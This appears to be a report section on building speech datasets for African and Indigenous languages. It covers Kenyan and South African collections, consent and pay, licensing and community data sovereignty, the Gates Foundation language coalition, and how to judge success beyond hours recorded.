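The Kenyan part is the best documented. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech from some 4,700 speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. The team chose these languages to represent Kenya's main language families and reach as many speakers as possible. This is a sensible use of limited money, but it disadvantages small languages. More than 50 of Kenya's 60 or so languages have no public digital resources.

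In about three-quarters of the recordings, people spoke spontaneously for up to 90 seconds, answering a question or describing a picture. In the rest, they read sentences aloud. Read speech is easier to process because the text already exists, but it lacks the pauses, dialect and language mixing of ordinary speech. The team reserved 40% of the data for farming and food, where it expected people to use the software.

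Who writes the questions also matters. In Kenya, local teams wrote them in English or Swahili and then translated them. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African part, which covers seven languages. Teams there wrote the questions for spontaneous speech directly in each language, so the wording or subject was less likely to follow an English original.

### Dialects, spelling and missing elders

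A project that must choose among dialects usually favours the one with the most speakers or prestige. Wanzare and colleagues gave priority to dialects common in formal media, such as those used on Luo radio. All the Somali recordings are in the northern variety on which the written standard is based, and 97% of the Maa recordings are in Maasai and 3% in Samburu. This makes the data useful to many people quickly, but the software may work less well for speakers of other dialects. Missions created a similar imbalance when they picked one dialect for a Bible.

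The team standardised the spelling of each language and gave transcribers common rules for accents and numbers. They marked words from other languages instead of removing them, so a speech recogniser can learn from speech that mixes languages.

The project aimed for equal numbers of men and women and at least 15% of speakers from each of five age groups. Women made up 41% of the speakers and men 48%, and the gender of the rest was not recorded. Of the speakers whose age is known, only about 9% were over 40. Some 64% had been to college or university. The app often failed on older, cheaper phones and used a lot of mobile data, which probably kept out some of the people a voice service is meant to help. Oral history depends on elders, so a project about it would need a different method.

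### Consent and pay

Kenyan contributors had to read and agree to the terms before they could create an account. Local organisers, often respected community figures, explained the project and answered questions. Individuals could refuse, but the researchers had already chosen the languages. These contributors' individual consent doesn't show whether a community as a whole agrees.

Many people were uneasy about giving their phone and identity numbers, which the team needed in order to pay them. The South African team required identity documents and a facial check to prevent fraud. Paying people fairly can therefore mean collecting more personal data, which a project should store separately from the recordings, as both teams did.

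Consent also has to cover what may happen later. Both collections allow commercial use by anyone. Before they agree, speakers need to know that companies may profit from their voices without paying them again, that nobody can recall every copy, and that deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

Wanzare and colleagues published their rates, which is unusually helpful to anyone planning a budget. A dollar was worth about 130 Kenyan shillings (Ksh).

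| Work in Kenya | Pay |
|---|---|
| Recording speech | Ksh 2,000 per accepted hour |
| Transcribing | Ksh 5,000 per hour |
| Reviewing transcripts | Ksh 3,500 per hour of review |
| Writing or translating a sentence to read aloud | Ksh 10 |

At these rates, the Kenyan speakers earned about $46,000 in total. An accepted hour can take much longer than an hour to record. In trials, an hour of raw recording held about 350 sentences, while an accepted hour required 800 to 1,000, so someone reading sentences would have earned roughly Ksh 700 to 875 ($5.40 to $6.70) per hour of recording. Wanzare and colleagues say all their rates were above Kenya's minimum wage.

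### Checking the recordings

Native speakers listened to the recordings and rejected about 1.5% to 5% of the read clips and 6% to 17% of the spontaneous ones because they were noisy, unclear or in the wrong language. A second group checked the reviewers' decisions, and the team verified a tenth of the transcripts twice to create a reliable test set.

Transcription takes longer than recording. All the spontaneous Maasai and Somali speech has transcripts, but only 60% of the Dholuo does. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces over 11,000 hours in 21 African languages, with about 1,250 transcribed for speech recognition. Transcribed hours are therefore a better measure for comparing collections than total hours.

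Poor documentation can make good data hard to use. CLEAR Global reports that some Kikuyu training data contained unexplained tags for pauses and for words from other languages. Wanzare and colleagues' guidelines use the same two tags, so the data may have come from an early release of their project. A short note explaining the tags would have let other researchers remove them.

The South African team also found that it had accidentally included English sentences from existing publications in the material speakers read aloud. Speakers translated these sentences into Zulu as they read, so the scoring software counted correct Zulu transcripts as errors.

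### What a licence can and cannot control

Both the Kenyan and South African collections use CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit its makers. The Kenyan release also prohibits surveillance, discrimination and exploitation, and the South African one restricts voice cloning. But CC BY does not allow additional legal restrictions, as Marivate and colleagues note, so it is doubtful whether either team could enforce its ethical rules through the licence.

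Two alternative data licences come from Africa. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) has one set of terms for users in Africa or other developing countries and another for users elsewhere, who may have to share benefits. The Esethu licence puts licensing revenue into new data and local jobs.

In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days for Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, permits only uses that respect Māori customs and benefit Māori people. Companies need Te Hiku's permission to use the data, which it can refuse.

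The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They set out what a community should be able to expect, but only a contract or law can make them binding. In a community data trust, trustees hold the data and decide on each request to use it in the community's interest.

| Form of control | What it can prevent | What it cannot enforce |
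|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Use without credit | Limits on purpose, or payment |
| NOODL or Esethu | Free commercial use by outsiders, if they keep to the terms | Payment by a company that hides its use |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Use that the guardians have not approved | Limits on Māori speech from other sources |
| CARE principles | Nothing without a contract, policy or law | Compliance by someone who never agreed to them |
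| Data trust | Copying, if the data stays on the trust's own computers | Control over a model after it leaves those computers |

Local control of language data has limits. In 2022 OpenAI listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio, gathered from the internet, in the training data for its speech recogniser, Whisper. Keoni Mahelona and colleagues at Te Hiku objected that the company had taken the language without Māori consent. The organisation's licence could restrict how people who accepted its terms used Te Hiku's recordings, but it did not cover Māori speech on other websites.

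Even when a community controls its data, it is hard to enforce the terms of use. AI companies seldom publish their training data, so a community may never learn of a breach. In some countries, the law allows developers to copy works for training without permission, which weakens a licence. The most dependable protection is to avoid handing over copies, for example by having developers run their software on the trust's computers. The trust then has to check whether the finished model can reproduce people's words or voices.

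Restrictions also delay people who want to use the data. A student or small company in Nairobi can start using an open dataset the same day but may wait months for a trust to approve access to a restricted one. Marivate and colleagues chose openness for this reason, while acknowledging that standard licences often neglect community control. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews projects in Māori, Irish, Guaraní and Inuktitut and argues that community control is essential to ethical work. An open licence may be the better choice for farming questions in an official language, but it is a poor choice for ceremonial songs.

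### The Gates Foundation coalition

The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (September 21, 2026) introduced a coalition of 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, Masakhane, the World Bank and a Senegalese ministry. The coalition aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years.

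In the Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories promise to build shared data under open licences, measure progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty. The statement also calls for investment in local organisations and local ownership. It supports both open licences and data sovereignty but does not explain what happens when a community wants to restrict its data.

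The announcement includes no budget for the coalition. The $1 billion that the Gates Foundation committed the previous week to AI work in health, education and farming is separate. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments. The partners have not yet decided how to govern the coalition.

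Some of the sharpest comments come from signatories. CODI (2026), a coalition that campaigns for more languages online, writes that scale matters only with follow-through, and calls on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages. E.M. Lewis-Jong heads Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can share data on their own terms. She calls the use of scraped internet text AI's "original sin". Elizabeth Kelly, an Anthropic executive, acknowledged that the company's products lag in many African languages.

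The goal has two weaknesses. It doesn't define how well a tool must work before someone counts as "able to use" it, so a company could meet the goal with a poor voice service. It also counts people, so partners could make most of their progress with a few hundred large languages, which would help many people but leave thousands of small languages much as they are. The published list of signatories doesn't include Te Hiku Media or any Indigenous government, the kinds of organization most likely to press for a right to refuse.

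### Secret and sacred knowledge

Some knowledge is missing from the record because communities choose to keep it private, as Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher in Canada, points out in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*. He adds that consulting these communities takes time and money, which companies racing each other are reluctant to spend.

Bird describes a data collection project that respected such limits. In Kabulwarnamyo, an Aboriginal settlement of about 50 people, eight residents recorded tours of the same 18 places in Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers. A senior elder approved the route so that it avoided secret or sacred sites. Bird reminded the guides not to disclose secret knowledge and paid them the standard rate for cultural work. They could stop or start again at any time, and one started again.

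The recordings total 1 hour and 41 minutes and stay in the community. Bird decided keeping them there was the only way to be sure how people would use them. They are of little use to a company training a model, but newcomers can play them at each place to learn the language and how to behave there. The recordings also leave things unexplained, so that a listener has to ask a local person.

It is safest to leave restricted knowledge out of the training data. Developers shouldn't ask a community for a full list of forbidden subjects, since the list could reveal what it was meant to protect. They could have the community's own reviewers examine material before it leaves the community, and train the model to refer certain questions to local authorities. Other knowledge has to be learned through practice. A model can describe how to weave a basket, but a learner still needs someone to correct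 how she uses her hands.

### Archives held abroad

Some material is already in foreign museums and libraries. *Indigenizing Digital History* describes how twentieth-century collectors tried, sometimes by force, to "salvage" cultures they thought were disappearing. The institution or collector often holds the copyright, so a library's permission to use a recording may not reflect the wishes of the people recorded or their descendants.

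Returning the originals gives a community the most control, but an institution can also share control with the community. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders, which are now in the Library of Congress. The library has restored the sound digitally and worked with the Passamaquoddy on how to present it. The community has added its own titles and explanations, along with labels in which it asks users to credit the Passamaquoddy and not to use the recordings commercially. A program that copies web pages can ignore these labels.

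A digital copy is only a partial return. The British Library scanned manuscripts from Yogyakarta, but the originals are still in London. Scanning can also do harm. Colonial police files may name informers or detainees whose families still live nearby, and putting the files in a training corpus would spread those names. An archive should ask the people concerned before it releases such material, and withhold it if they refuse.

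Old dictionaries and grammars are often an easier place to start. CLEAR Global found that many good ones for African languages exist only in print, often free of copyright. Text-recognition software reads the scans too poorly, so people would have to retype the books. In translation experiments, example sentences with their translations, taken from grammar books, helped more than the complete grammars. Projects with little money should therefore retype these sentence pairs before the grammatical explanations.

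### Judging success beyond volume

Accuracy on speakers who are not in the training data is a better measure of a speech dataset than its hours of recordings. When Marivate and colleagues trained Whisper further on their recordings, its word error rate fell from 223% to 13% in Setswana and from 190% to 12% in Xitsonga. The test speakers were new, but they came from the same project and recorded in the same way.

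A test on older recordings of South African speech gave a more mixed result. The model trained on the new collection got 29% of words wrong, twice as many as a model trained on the older recordings. But on the new recordings, the model trained on the older ones got 71% of words wrong, compared with 24% for the model trained on the new collection. The new collection prepares a model for more kinds of speech, but older data is still useful.

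Adding more hours of recorded speech also helps some languages more than others. Increasing the recordings from 50 hours to 250 cut the error rate in Xhosa from 40% to 24%. In Venda, the last 100 hours made no difference, so the money might have been better spent on recording other dialects or older speakers. Artificial speech cannot yet replace recordings. Adding it improved CLEAR Global's models for Dholuo and Chichewa by only around 6%, and they were still not good enough for practical use.

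Speakers need a say in the tests as well as the data. They can choose the questions, decide which answers are acceptable and judge whether a mistake matters. Several people should score the same answers, because CLEAR Global found that ratings sometimes depended more on who scored the answers than on which model wrote them.

Bird suggests asking how much of the money went to Indigenous participants, which products reached them, and whether they could keep those products running after the project ended. Smart and colleagues want companies and universities to pass on the know-how to build models, so that communities can do so on their own terms. A project could report its spending in these categories beside its error rates. It should also count how many speakers still use the service months later without being paid to, and how many went back to English or Swahili.

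For some communities, none of these figures would measure the main aim. Bird cites an Australian survey in which most people cared more about strengthening their connection with their language and culture than about becoming fluent. A project's participants would have to judge for themselves whether it had strengthened that connection.
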